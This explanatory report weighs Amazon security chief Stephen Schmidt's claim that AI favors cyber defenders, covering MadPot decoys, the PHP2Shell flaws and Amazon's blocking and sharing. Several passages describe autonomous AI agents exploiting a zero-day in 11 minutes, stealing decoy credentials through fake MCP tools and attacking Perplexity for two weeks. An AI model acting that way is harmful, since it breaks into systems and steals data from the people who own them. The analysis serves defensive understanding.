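# Stephen Schmidt on AI for Cyber Defense and Amazon's Threat Intelligence Systems

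## Schmidt's case that AI favors defenders, and the case against it

Stephen Schmidt, a former FBI official, is Amazon's chief security officer. He took the job in 2022 after running security for 12 years at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. AWS rents computers and storage to other organizations, including the CIA, so Schmidt's teams guard much more than Amazon's own data. In 2025 he said that artificial intelligence was so far helping defenders of computer systems more than attackers.

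The claim that AI improves defense more than attack is called the defender advantage. Much of the dispute over it depends on threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their tools and their infrastructure that defenders can act on. Defenders can gather it with a honeypot, a decoy system that looks like a real server or database and records what attackers do to it. Amazon runs a worldwide network of these decoys, called MadPot, along with automated tools that analyze the recordings and act on them. Each decoy in the network is called a sensor. The most valuable thing a sensor can record is an attack through a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers use before its maker has released a fix. Public disclosure means announcing a flaw to everyone, usually along with the fix. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction.

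### The argument of 2025

Schmidt made the claim most fully in an interview with a business-technology newsletter, Runtime's *Amazon CSO Steve Schmidt*. The interview appears to date from on or close to June 10, 2025, and attackers' use of AI changed a great deal over the next year and a half. The issue that carried excerpts, Runtime's *Why AI agents aren't attacking your database (yet)*, also covered outages at Heroku and ChatGPT and a new deal between OpenAI and Google Cloud, which suggests that date. Schmidt also spoke at an AWS summit in Washington that day, according to a photo caption in CyberScoop's *How Amazon Web Services uses AI to be a security ‘force multiplier’*.

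Schmidt did not set the argument out in steps. What follows is a reconstruction, mostly from that interview, with one half of the last premise taken from an earlier one:

1. Amazon observes attackers at very large scale (about a billion potential threat interactions a day, by Schmidt's count in 2025), so its judgment of what they are doing deserves weight.
2. AI shortens defensive work that used to be slow, above all the review of new software and the investigation of incidents.
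3. AI changes how attackers write their code but not how the code works, so existing ways of detecting and responding to attacks still apply.
4. AI spreads expert knowledge to people who lack it, both junior staff and firms too small to have a proper security team.

Schmidt told Runtime that, from what Amazon could observe, attackers were using AI mainly to write convincing phishing emails and other lures, and seldom to automate the break-in itself. AI also let less skilled people produce malicious code. He called it an accelerant to existing techniques and warned against treating it as magic. He said his teams can tell automated attempts from hand-crafted ones fairly reliably, because the tools differ and the attacks unfold differently.

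Schmidt's own description of the attackers raises a difficulty here. He divided them into criminals who search in bulk for any machine they can use and quieter groups, often working for governments, that choose their targets. The quieter groups borrow the criminals' tools to blend in and keep their best techniques for the hardest targets. Decoys are not hard targets, so Amazon will learn a lot about ordinary attacks from a billion interactions a day, but less about the kind that a bank or a ministry most fears.

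Schmidt said that newer engineers at Amazon can draw on a model trained on past security reviews, and so on what senior colleagues found in them. He expected the largest gains outside Amazon, among "people who don't have the security teams that I do," he told Fortune in an interview reported in *Amazon’s security chief says he would be ‘astonished’* (Jones, 2024). For example, a small company that writes its own software could have an AI product check the code. This was a forecast, and Jones noted that Amazon profits when companies buy its services. If AI gives a novice defender some of an expert's knowledge, it also does so for a novice attacker, which is what Schmidt meant when he said that AI was lowering the barrier to entry for adversaries.

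None of the four premises directly compares attackers and defenders. Faster reviews and better-informed juniors show that defenders gain something, but not that they gain more than attackers. To show that, Schmidt needs a reason to think the attackers' gain is small. Only the third premise, on detection, supplies one, so his argument depends mostly on it.

Schmidt said defenders had the advantage "at least for a brief period of time," but he did not know whether it would last. He also said nobody had yet seen a real end-to-end automated attack, in which a person names a target in plain English and an AI system carries out the whole operation with any sophistication.

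### From 2025 to December 2026

By the following spring, Schmidt was talking about a different danger. TechCrunch recorded a conversation with him at the HumanX conference in San Francisco and released it on May 13, 2026. According to the episode summary, *why your AI agents are your biggest security risk* (Bellan, Korosec and colleagues, 2026), he was most focused on the risk inside companies from AI tools that staff use without approval and agents that hold real permissions. Amazon responds by tracing every action of an agent back to a human, according to the same summary. The summary also describes attackers at every skill level as sharper, faster and harder to contain, though those are TechCrunch's words, not Schmidt's.

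Schmidt's theme at AWS's annual re:Invent conference in December 2026 was speed. Knight (2026), in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*, reported an interview in which he said that problems that once took days, weeks or months to develop now arrive in seconds, and that defenders have to move much more quickly. His example was a sensor that an adversary had tripped after 87 seconds, where it "used to be hours at least." That number is less dramatic than it sounds, because Schmidt had already told Runtime in 2025 that somebody finds a new sensor in about 90 seconds, and because 87 seconds is a record rather than a typical time. For decoys that imitate AI software, the median wait for a first attempt at exploitation in 2026 was 107 minutes, according to Amazon figures that Antipov (2026) relayed in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*.

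Schmidt said that Russia, China and other large state actors can now attack far more widely, but "they're not necessarily getting better at what they do." This fits the earlier picture of AI as an accelerant. The wider attacks affect defenders very unevenly, however. A company whose defenses stop a given attack automatically can stop it a thousand times, while one that was safe only because no capable attacker had time for it has lost that protection, even if attackers have learned nothing new. Schmidt drew part of this conclusion himself, saying that the added breadth puts many more people at risk.

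In these remarks, Schmidt neither repeated nor withdrew the 2025 claim. He may be urging defenders to hurry because he thinks they are losing their lead, or because he thinks they have a lead worth keeping. His comments about speed and breadth are consistent with either explanation.

### The case that attackers are gaining

Some of the best evidence against Schmidt's case comes from Amazon. In early 2026 his colleague CJ Moses described on the AWS Security Blog how a Russian-speaking criminal had used several commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate devices (a make of network firewall) in over 55 countries. Moses presented the case as a sign that such services let even unsophisticated attackers work at scale. Between October 3 and November 5 that year, MadPot sensors recorded requests from AI agents running on ARTEX, a free framework for testing the security of computer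 systems. The requests contained pieces of the agents' working memory from real criminal campaigns.

On November 20, Amazon reported an attack very close to the kind Schmidt had said did not yet exist. *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (TECH+, 2026) reports that hackers' AI agents found and exploited an unknown flaw in about 11 minutes, then took control of a university's server. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaw was in MONAI Label, a tool for labeling medical images, and that the US government has since told its agencies to patch it. Amazon said that "agentic offensive operations are already happening." Schmidt's 2025 observation may well have been right when he made it, but it no longer holds.

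Evidence from the security company Wiz suggests that these are not isolated cases. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), posted on November 23, described explosive growth in successful attacks by AI agents over the previous three weeks. Wiz had linked nine disclosed incidents to the trend at the end of October, and vendors had since disclosed another twenty. Requests for help from Wiz's incident-response team had tripled. One campaign, which Wiz tied with varying confidence to activity at more than a dozen organizations, went after stolen passwords, open storage and sign-up pages all at once. Most of its attempts failed, but at one victim the operator used stolen credentials for a code repository to reach the victim's cloud systems and copy its secrets. A second stolen credential led to full control of a cluster of servers.

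Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and the number of disclosed incidents will rise when companies become more willing to disclose them. A count of successful attacks also leaves out the attempts that defenders stopped. But a threefold rise in calls for help is harder to explain by a change in reporting habits, and McCarthy and Ramati described specific intrusions and the traces those intrusions left.

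The episode that drew the most attention took place inside MadPot, where Amazon had set up a sensor to pose as a Model Context Protocol server. The protocol is a standard that connects AI models to outside tools, and Amazon had stocked the sensor with fake tools that appeared to give access to cloud credentials. A visitor asked for the list of tools, and 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions it picked the one that returned credentials and used it correctly. By Antipov's account, it carried out 94 actions in 12 minutes and 42 seconds without a syntax error. It explored what it took to be a company's cloud storage and user accounts, and it tried five ways of getting data out, changing its approach after each failure.

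Amazon has only moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a well-written script could have matched the speed. The evidence for an agent is that Amazon had invented the tools, so no script could have known them in advance, and that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed tactics. A larger reservation is that the server was a decoy with synthetic data, and nobody tried to stop the intruder. Amazon measured how fast an agent can work once it is inside, which is little evidence of whether it could have got into a defended company.

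Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, reported that an autonomous AI agent spent two weeks that autumn, in late October and early November, trying to steal its cloud credentials, and that every attempt failed. When the attack escalated, one of Perplexity's own AI products flagged the surge of new accounts. This fits Schmidt's argument that AI favors defenders. But the investigation also found evidence that the same attacker had already breached two other companies, according to *Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials* (Faisal, 2026).

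Security vendors disagree about whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) called this partly a sales pitch but also a remarkable admission. At Google Cloud, which also sells security, deSouza (2026) sided with Schmidt in *How AI leverages deep context as the defender’s advantage*. Both fear and confidence can help sell security products, so neither man's position is strong evidence.

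Google's podcast hosts asked Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and author, whether AI would be a net advantage for defenders or attackers (Rosenblatt, *How AI can boost defenders*, February 2026). Schneier expects an arms race lasting several years. He thinks attackers will gain more in the short term, because the world runs on old code full of flaws that AI can find, and because attackers have no bureaucracy or procurement department to slow them down. In the long term he would bet on the defenders. A flaw that a defender fixes stays fixed, and new software should contain very few flaws once programmers have AI tools that catch them as they write. Attackers also already work at computer speed, so defenders have room to catch up.

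Schneier thinks defenders are behind but will eventually lead, whereas Schmidt thought they were ahead in 2025 and might not stay there. They disagree partly because they have different defenders in mind. When Schmidt said "we," he was speaking for Amazon, which writes much of its own software, reviews it before launch and can repair it at will. Schneier had in mind organizations that run software bought from vendors, who may not want customers modifying it every other day. He also thinks many firms stay vulnerable because it is cheaper, since other people bear much of the cost of a breach. Schmidt could therefore be right about Amazon and Schneier about nearly everyone else. They disagree more directly about the tools. Schneier said in February that he had not yet seen good defensive AI, eight months after Schmidt had described Amazon's as a success.

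### Whether old methods of detection still work

The evidence from late 2026 bears most directly on the premise that AI changes how attack code is written but not how it works. On the narrow point Schmidt holds up well. The agents that Wiz tracked were noisy. They hammered at every entrance and even labeled their own work with words such as "pentest." Wiz caught them with rules that take no account of whether a human or an AI is behind the activity, because a stolen credential used in an odd place looks much the same in either case. Amazon, too, found the old weaknesses behind the new attacks, by Faisal's account of the MadPot research: exposed credentials, misconfigured services and accounts with too many permissions. (The labels are a gift that attackers can stop giving whenever they like. The odd behavior is harder to hide.)

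Detection that relies on recognizing known threats has suffered. Much everyday defense works this way, as when one organization reports the internet address an attack came from and others block it. The campaign that Wiz described used a new residential address for almost every request, more than 220 of them against a single target, and McCarthy and Ramati concluded that blocking addresses and sharing such indicators "do very little" against such attacks. Recognition also fails against a flaw nobody has seen before, and an agent that can find one in 11 minutes makes such flaws more common. According to Antipov, more than 70 percent of the exploits aimed at AI systems in 2026 were new to MadPot. That figure covers attacks on AI software, whether people or AI carried them out, but it is consistent with this trend.

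Schmidt's premise also doesn't account for time. Suppose all 94 actions against the decoy would have set off an existing alarm at a real company. If an analyst takes an hour to read the alarm, the intruder has been gone for 45 minutes. The detection method works, but too late to stop the intruder. Schmidt's remarks at re:Invent suggest that he sees this, and they shift the argument from whether defenders can recognize an attack to whether they can do so soon enough, and for enough people.

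The two sides now disagree on three questions. The first is whether Amazon's decoys reveal new attacks before they become widespread, given that the most careful attackers have reason to avoid decoys. The second is whether the advantage that Amazon and Perplexity have extends to other companies, including the two that the same agent apparently breached. The third is whether AI lets a security team respond within the few minutes that an attacking agent needs.

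## Whether decoy servers reveal attacks early: how MadPot works

A decoy gives early warning only if somebody recognizes the recorded attack in time to act. MadPot keeps a full history of what touches its sensors, but recognizing an attack in that history is harder and sometimes happens much later.

### From first contact to finding

MadPot began with Nima Sharifi Mehr, an AWS security engineer who was looking for new ways to gather intelligence about attackers. It is unclear when, because AWSInsider's *AWS Pulls Back the Curtain on 'MadPot,' Its Internal Security Intelligence Tech* (2023) gives conflicting dates. According to the article, Amazon had hunted botnets (networks of hijacked computers) this way "for over a decade," which would mean since 2013 or earlier, but Sharifi Mehr had the idea in the "late 2010s." The second date is probably safer because the article puts it in quotation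 marks, apparently as Amazon's own wording.

Mark Ryland, a director of security at Amazon, described how MadPot works in *How AWS threat intelligence deters threat actors*, a 2023 post on the AWS Security Blog. When Amazon starts a new sensor, nobody advertises it and no real system depends on it, so no customer traffic could hide an attack. A scanner, which is a program that tries one internet address after another and notes which ones answer, finds the sensor within about 90 seconds. About three minutes after that, on average, an attacker, usually also a program, tries to break in.

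How much Amazon learns next depends on how convincing the decoy is. A simple decoy logs the first request and gives little or no answer. A more elaborate one responds as a real machine would, so the attacker continues and reveals more. One such decoy kept the apparent AI agent busy for nearly 13 minutes. Elaborate decoys also helped Amazon capture the commands that Sandworm, a Russian state hacking group, uses after breaking in.

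MadPot runs the malware it captures in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no harm, and analyzes the code and the connections it tries to make. In the interview Knight reported, Schmidt said Amazon also takes attackers' tools apart to work out how to block them. Software then compares the results with what other sensors have recorded. One strange request proves little, but if hundreds of sensors receive the same request and each attempt leads back to the same control server, the requests are part of a campaign. When the evidence is strong enough to support a finding, such as that a particular address controls a botnet, Amazon's blocking services can act on it.

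MadPot can record evidence of an attack long before anyone recognizes it. Amazon's researchers found an unusual signature in data that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state espionage group, had sent to a sensor. They searched MadPot's stored history and found the same signature in requests going back to August 2021. Amazon had thought the earlier activity was harmless and came from a reconnaissance tool. The discovery contributed to a US government advisory in May 2023, 21 months after the first of those requests. The stored history was valuable to the investigators, but an organization that Volt Typhoon attacked in 2022 probably got no warning from it.

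### What the volume and speed figures measure

According to Ryland, MadPot's sensors received more than 100 million contacts a day in 2023, or roughly 1,200 a second. The system classified about 500,000 of them, or 0.5 percent, as malicious. In 2025 Schmidt gave Runtime a figure of a billion a day, or roughly 11,600 a second, but he did not say how many of those were malicious.

The tenfold rise in contacts over about two years could reflect more sensors rather than more attacks. A scanner that sweeps the internet contacts every sensor in its path, so ten times as many sensors would record ten times as many contacts from the same attacker activity. Contacts per sensor would be a better measure, but neither Ryland nor Schmidt said how many sensors there were. The number of contacts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), another company's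 count of attacks on one pair of software flaws, lists 239,439 sessions in about a week from only 414 attacking addresses, or about 580 sessions per address.

Scanners already needed only 90 seconds to find a new sensor in 2023, by Ryland's account, so the 90 and 87 seconds that Schmidt gave in 2025 and 2026 show almost no change. Over those three years criminals went from experimenting with AI to running agents that break into servers. If AI were what made discovery fast, the time should have fallen. (Two identical round numbers two years apart could also mean that nobody had measured again.)

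Ordinary scanning is enough to explain a wait of that length. Suppose 1,000 independent scanners each sweep the whole internet once a day, in random order. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a new address would get its first visit after about 86 seconds on average.

Schmidt told Runtime that scanning was about as heavy many years ago, but that attackers then waited a day or two after a sweep before trying to break in, while by 2025 they waited three minutes or less. He did not attribute the faster attacks to AI. Ryland's post also gives the three-minute figure, so most of the acceleration had happened by 2023, and the slower times Schmidt recalled at re:Invent must be older than that.

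It's not clear what Schmidt meant when he said that an adversary had "tripped" the sensor in 2026. If the 87 seconds ended with a first probe, nothing has changed since 2023. If they ended with an attempt to break in, that attacker took about half the usual time or less, though this is a single case.

### PHP2Shell: a recording four days before the fixes

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites whose language is known. In August 2026, researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two flaws in it, now known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the researchers kept the flaws secret while the PHP Foundation prepared fixes for October 21. On October 20, a pseudonymous user on the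 forum Hacker News leaked some details, and organizations including the University of Vienna took their websites offline. The fixes came out the next day.

Amazon then announced that MadPot had recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes and three days before the leak. The request came through a commercial anonymization network, which Amazon took as a sign of a malicious actor. This is weak evidence, since a researcher testing the flaws discreetly might use the same kind of service.

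Nobody has explained how the visitor knew about the flaws. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reported that CJ Moses, who wrote Amazon's post, said it was unclear. The forum leak came too late to be the source. However, people other than the researchers who worked on the flaws in August may have known about them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. An attacker could also have found the flaws independently, perhaps with AI, since the August audit had used an AI model to show that they were exploitable.

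Other networks allow a partial check on Amazon's date. The security company OffSeq, which owns one of them, published *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) the day after the fixes. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, also reported what it had seen.

| Network | Earliest sighting (UTC) | Time before the fixes | Limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MadPot | October 17 | Four days | Only Amazon reports anything this early |
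| OffSeq | October 20, 21:57 | About 16 hours | OffSeq has lower confidence in the match |
| Cloudflare | October 21, early morning | Up to 10 hours | Shows attempts after the leak |
| GreyNoise | October 21, 08:36 | About 5 hours | The count starts that day |

Amazon's and Cloudflare's sightings on the morning of October 21 support one another. MadPot recorded attempts between 2 and 8 a.m. that were varied enough for Amazon to suspect several attackers, and Cloudflare logged thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the fixes. The leak was already public by then, so this activity is unsurprising. OffSeq's earliest sighting, on the day of the leak, is less certain because the requests lacked the clearest sign of the attack. OffSeq first received requests with that sign at 16:21 on October 21, after the fixes. GreyNoise's count excludes activity before October 21, so it cannot confirm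 or contradict what Amazon recorded on October 17.

Other traffic in records like these could be mistaken for the attack. Fastly, another company that carries web traffic, warned that two look-alike campaigns were running alongside the real PHP2Shell traffic. But OffSeq searched six weeks of its own records from before October 20 and found no instance of the attack's clearest mark. If the request that MadPot recorded carried that mark, a coincidence is unlikely.

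MadPot's size could explain why it recorded something that OffSeq did not. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions. If 10,000 of those 41 million were decoys and an attacker tried the flaws on 10,000 services at random, the attacker would hit between two and three decoys on average, with about a 91 percent chance of hitting at least one. With 13 decoys, OffSeq's number before counting those it runs for tenants, the chance would be about 0.3 percent.

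### Did Amazon know on October 17?

The reports give the date of the attempt but not the date anyone at Amazon understood it. Knight wrote that MadPot had "flagged" the attempts four days early, which suggests an alert at the time. Riley wrote only that the network "recorded" the first attempt. The title of Amazon's post, in which its team "identifies PHP2Shell exploitation prior to public disclosure," fits either account.

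It seems more likely that Amazon found the attempt later by searching its records. To recognize it on October 17, Amazon would have had to realize that an odd request exploited a flaw very few people knew about. After the fixes came out, its researchers could search stored records for the pattern, as they had with Volt Typhoon. Amazon published nothing about the attempt until then, and neither Poireault nor Riley mentions a private warning to the PHP Foundation. Unless Amazon raised an alarm that day, the recording helped investigators date the first attempt but did not lead to a warning.

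The attempt may also have been harmless. According to Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell有多嚴重*, Amazon did not know whether it would have worked on a real system, and said that none of the attacks its decoys had recorded succeeded. GreyNoise first saw a successful break-in on October 28, on one of its own vulnerable sensors. The same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. We can infer little from these break-ins about what the visitor of October 17 could do.

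### What decoys miss

A decoy records only the attackers who connect to it. Someone who wants one ministry's files can go straight to that ministry's servers without touching a decoy. The calculation above assumed that the attacker picked targets at random. An attacker who used the PHP flaws against 50 chosen organizations would have had no chance of hitting a decoy, however many Amazon ran.

Attackers can also learn to recognize decoys. Ryland wrote that attackers know such systems exist and often change their techniques, and that Amazon keeps changing MadPot's behavior in response. An attacker who suspects a decoy can leave or send it only uninteresting traffic. Amazon's figures cannot show how many attackers do this.

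Some capable groups, including Sandworm and Volt Typhoon, have interacted with MadPot's sensors. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* reports that MadPot also recorded attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw before the flaw was publicly disclosed. But a group has to try its technique fairly widely before it is likely to hit a decoy, and the most careful groups have the least reason to do that.

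## Whether the warnings protect others in time: automated blocking and sharing

Amazon can use its findings to protect other organizations by blocking the attacker's traffic for them or by telling someone who can act. Blocking takes minutes but covers only Amazon's own customers. Amazon can warn anyone, though some warnings have taken months.

### From a sensor to a blocked connection

Automated blocking stops traffic judged malicious without a person deciding each case. AWS's *Real-time malware defense*, a post written after November 4, 2025, describes an example from October 2025. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in Control Web Panel, a program that hosting companies use to manage servers, and their malware came from a single internet domain.

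1. The attacker sent a MadPot sensor a harmless command to see whether the flaw worked there.
2. A second command told the server to download a script from the domain and run it.
3. The sensor downloaded the script, as a vulnerable server would. MadPot's analysis showed that the script would install Mythic, a program for controlling computers remotely.
4. The analysis also revealed the numerical address behind the domain and the channels through which Mythic would receive orders.
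5. Amazon's software checked these details, turned them into firewall rules, tested the rules' effect on performance and sent them to customers' firewalls worldwide. This took up to 30 minutes from MadPot's analysis.
6. From then on, a vulnerable server under attack might still run the attacker's command, but the firewall would stop it from looking up the domain or connecting to the address. The download would fail.

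Two Amazon services use these findings. GuardDuty, a detection service, alerts a customer whose machine tries to contact the domain. AWS Network Firewall cuts the connection if the customer has turned on an option called active threat defense.

According to AWS, firewall customers had this protection before November 4, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. The lead was at most five weeks. The example explains the mechanism well, but it doesn't show how many attacks the firewall stopped. AWS gives no count of the connections it cut, and describes the last step as what the firewall "would have" done.

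Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on how long the campaign lasts. Suppose an attacker hits a decoy at the start, MadPot analyzes the attack at once, and the attacker then works through the other targets at a steady rate. In 30 minutes, the attacker would reach about 2 percent of the targets in a day-long campaign and half of them in an hour-long one. The apparent AI agent inside Amazon's decoy finished in under 13 minutes, so a rule based on its first move would have come too late to stop it there. The rule would help the next victim only if the agent used the same servers again.

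Much of this blocking stops attacks that use old flaws. Of 20 flaws that attackers used to try to deliver malware to MadPot over 90 days, 15 have catalog numbers from 2024 or earlier, and one dates from 2017. Blocking such attacks mainly protects customers who have not installed the fixes.

MadPot can detect a malicious domain only if an attacker uses it against a decoy or if it resembles one that MadPot has already identified. Mithra, a neural network that ranks domains by how likely they are to be malicious, draws on the domains that Amazon's customers look up. It is built on a graph with 3.5 billion nodes and 48 billion links, according to CJ Moses's 2024 post, *How AWS tracks the cloud's biggest security threats and helps shut them down*. Moses did not say what the nodes represent, but in systems of this kind they are typically domains and addresses. A new domain that shares an address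 with known malware servers can then get a bad score before anyone reports an attack.

Each day, Mithra scores every domain looked up within AWS and identifies an average of 182,000 new malicious ones. GuardDuty receives the highest-confidence domains. Moses said that Mithra sometimes predicts malicious domains months before outside lists include them, and that it makes fewer mistakes, but he gave no error rate. If only 1 percent of those 182,000 were harmless, Mithra would wrongly flag 1,820 domains a day. Amazon has good reason to alert more freely than it blocks, because a false GuardDuty alert wastes an analyst's time, while a false block could disrupt a legitimate business.

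### Who gets the protection

Amazon protects its own network first, which also benefits many of its customers. At re:Invent in 2026, Schmidt said that what Amazon learns from attackers' tools protects customers' traffic without any action on their part, Knight reported. Moses had described the policy to Computer Weekly: "We handle the threats so customers don't have to."

Most of this default protection comes from Sonaris, a system that uses statistics and machine learning to find and restrict malicious scanning. Chris Betz, then AWS's chief information security officer, described it in *How AWS uses active defense to help protect customers from security threats* (2024). He wrote that over 12 months Sonaris denied more than 27 billion attempts to find storage that customers had left open by mistake, and nearly 2.7 trillion attempts to find vulnerable services on rented servers. Like MadPot's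 count of contacts, those totals are a poor measure of the number of attackers.

Betz also reported much better evidence, from a test in which Amazon set up two large groups of decoys and put only one behind the defenses that Sonaris feeds. In September 2024, the protected group received 83 percent fewer attempts at abuse. Few other Amazon figures can be compared with what would have happened without the system.

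However, the test counts only traffic that MadPot recognized as malicious, and only from attackers who touched decoys. It also measures attempts rather than break-ins. A server that would have faced 1,000 attempts a day still faces 170, and any one of them can succeed if the server has the flaw they all exploit.

Amazon also protects customers who leak their own access keys, which work like passwords. In late 2024, criminals used leaked keys to encrypt customers' stored files for ransom. AWS restricted what the leaked keys could do and worked with customers to deactivate more than 30,000 of them, according to a post by Stephen Goodman and Tom Scholl, *How AWS improves active defense to empower customers* (2025). One customer replaced a leaked key and then got a second warning, this time about the replacement. The customer's developers then discovered that their application was still leaking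 secrets.

This default protection supports Schmidt's hope that AI will help firms without a proper security team. A three-person company gets Sonaris at no extra cost, even if nobody there has heard of it, but only if the company uses AWS.

Customers have to opt in to the next layer of protection. GuardDuty is a paid service, and Amazon said in 2023 that tens of thousands of customers used it. Customers also have to turn on active threat defense, which was new when AWSInsider (2025) reported on it in June 2025. A company without security staff is the least likely to turn it on, or to read GuardDuty's alerts overnight.

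### When attackers share addresses with innocent users

Blocking an address can also cut off innocent people, because a commercial anonymization service sends many users' traffic through the same address. Security Affairs' *AWS* quotes an AWS report on attacks in December 2025 as finding that several hacking groups use the same large anonymization networks at once. The early PHP2Shell attempts raised the same problem, and *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), a bulletin from a company that sells address checks, argued for marking the addresses behind them "investigate" rather than "block."

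Amazon responds that it holds back when the evidence is ambiguous. Goodman and Scholl wrote that a network-wide block could disrupt customers' legitimate work, so in some cases AWS takes no action and lets each customer decide through Network Firewall. Betz wrote that Sonaris uses models of normal behavior to avoid restricting legitimate customers.

This policy is sensible, but attackers can exploit it by coming through a shared network, which makes them more likely to get past the default protection. Only customers who have turned on the firewall option can choose stricter blocking, and the innocent users whom the firewall blocks have no say in that choice. These posts contain no information on how often Amazon blocks someone wrongly.

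The Control Web Panel case shows a way around part of the problem. The attacks came from what looked like the exit of a virtual private network (VPN), a common anonymizing service, but the blocks AWS described applied to the server that hosted the malware, which innocent users have little reason to connect to. This method works only when the attacker needs an outside server, and someone who logs in with a stolen password may not need one.

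### Warnings outside Amazon's network

Amazon has to persuade others to act against threats outside its own network. In the 2023 post for AWS, Mark Ryland described a botnet that launched 15 to 20 attacks an hour, flooding its targets with traffic. Amazon blocked the botnet's control servers from its own network and automatically contacted the company that hosted them and the registrar of their domain name. The host took the servers offline in less than 48 hours, and the registrar removed the name in less than 72. If the host took nearly 48 hours, the botnet had time for about 720 to 960 more attacks at that rate.

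Ryland wrote that Amazon had reported nearly 2,000 control servers to hosts and registrars in the first half of 2023, but he did not say how many of them went offline, or how fast. He also wrote that Amazon had stopped more than 1.3 million outbound botnet attacks in the first quarter. He said Amazon had helped dismantle the sources of 230,000 attacks, but he gave that figure for both the first quarter and the first half, so one of the periods may be wrong.

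The Sandworm case is a better example of a timely warning. The Russian group tried to exploit a WatchGuard firewall flaw on a MadPot sensor. Amazon's researchers identified addresses and other distinctive features of the group's activity that also appeared in an attempted break-in at an AWS customer. Amazon told the customer, which promptly dealt with the flaw. Ryland thought the group might otherwise have gone on to attack the organizations the customer served. He did not say whether Amazon warned other owners of WatchGuard firewalls.

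The warning about Volt Typhoon was slower but much more widely available. The search of MadPot's history also found addresses the group had used in recent months, and Amazon gave its findings to the US government. The May 2023 advisory was public, so any critical infrastructure operator could use it, including those with no connection to Amazon.

Amazon sometimes directly contacts organizations that are not its customers. Around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it found websites that Russian groups were preparing for phishing attacks on Ukrainian government services. Moses wrote that Amazon added the findings to GuardDuty and gave them to the Ukrainian government. In another case, MadPot's sensors picked up signs that data was leaving a multinational food company. The company knew about the intrusion but believed the problem was resolved. It called in its incident-response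 team only after AWS's chief information security officer showed his counterpart live security logs during a late-night phone call.

### The Cisco and Citrix flaws

For all of these warnings, Amazon decided whom to tell and when, and outsiders rarely see how it makes those decisions. In the best-documented case, from 2025, one group of attackers exploited flaws in two widely used products: Citrix NetScaler, which many companies use for remote access, and Cisco's Identity Services Engine, which controls who may join a company's network. The Cisco flaw gave attackers an administrator's powers without a password.

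AWS's public account gives few dates. Moses gave more to CyberScoop for *Amazon pins Cisco, Citrix zero-day attacks to APT group*. Two notices from July 2025 help fill in the rest. CERT-EU, the team that protects EU institutions, published *Critical Vulnerabilities in Cisco ISE*, and Zero Day Initiative, a program that reports flaws to vendors, published *Cisco Identity Services Engine enableStrongSwanTunnel Deserialization of Untrusted Data*.

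| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | Attackers exploit the flaws before disclosure | CyberScoop |
| June 17 | Citrix discloses its flaw | CyberScoop |
| June 25 | Cisco publishes an advisory on two flaws | CERT-EU |
| Early July | Amazon discovers the earlier attacks | CyberScoop |
| July 10 | CISA lists the Citrix flaw as exploited | CyberScoop |
| July 16 | Cisco adds a third flaw to its advisory | CERT-EU |
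| July 17 | A technical description of the Cisco flaw appears | Zero Day Initiative |
| July 21 | Cisco learns of attempts to exploit the flaw | CyberScoop |
| November 12 | Amazon publishes its account | Decipher's *APT Targets Cisco and Citrix Zero Days* (2025) |

Accounts differ on when Amazon discovered the Citrix attack. In The Record's *'Advanced' hacker seen exploiting Cisco, Citrix zero-days*, an Amazon spokesperson put the discovery in May, while Moses put it in early July. If it was May, Amazon could have warned Citrix weeks before the flaw became public. If it was July, MadPot recorded the attack in time, but nobody recognized it until after the flaw was disclosed. July seems more likely, because Moses's account is more detailed and the spokesperson may have confused the start of the attacks with their discovery.

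It is also unclear when Amazon told Cisco. Moses said that Cisco informed its customers within hours of hearing from Amazon. If he meant Cisco's July 21 warning, Amazon took two weeks or more to pass on what it had found. But he may have meant the July 16 update, which probably first disclosed this flaw. CyberScoop dates the disclosure to June 25, but the July 17 technical description fits July 16 better.

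Amazon protected other defenders by keeping quiet until Cisco had a fix, because a public account could have shown more attackers where to look. By July 21, Cisco had disclosed the flaw, told customers which releases fixed it and warned of attempts to exploit it. The reason for keeping quiet then largely no longer applied, but Amazon didn't publish its account until 114 days later.

Cisco's customers did not need Amazon to tell them to install the fix, but they did not know that attackers had been using the flaw since May, and they had no description of the backdoor the attackers left behind. The backdoor was disguised as a normal Cisco component and ran entirely in memory, so it left few traces. Installing the fix in July would have kept new intruders out, but it would not have recovered anything an earlier intruder had taken.

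The delay also made past break-ins harder to find. On July 21, a company that kept its network logs for 90 days would have had records going back to April 22, before the earliest attacks Amazon reported. By November 12, its logs would have gone back only to August 14, and the records from May and June would have been gone.

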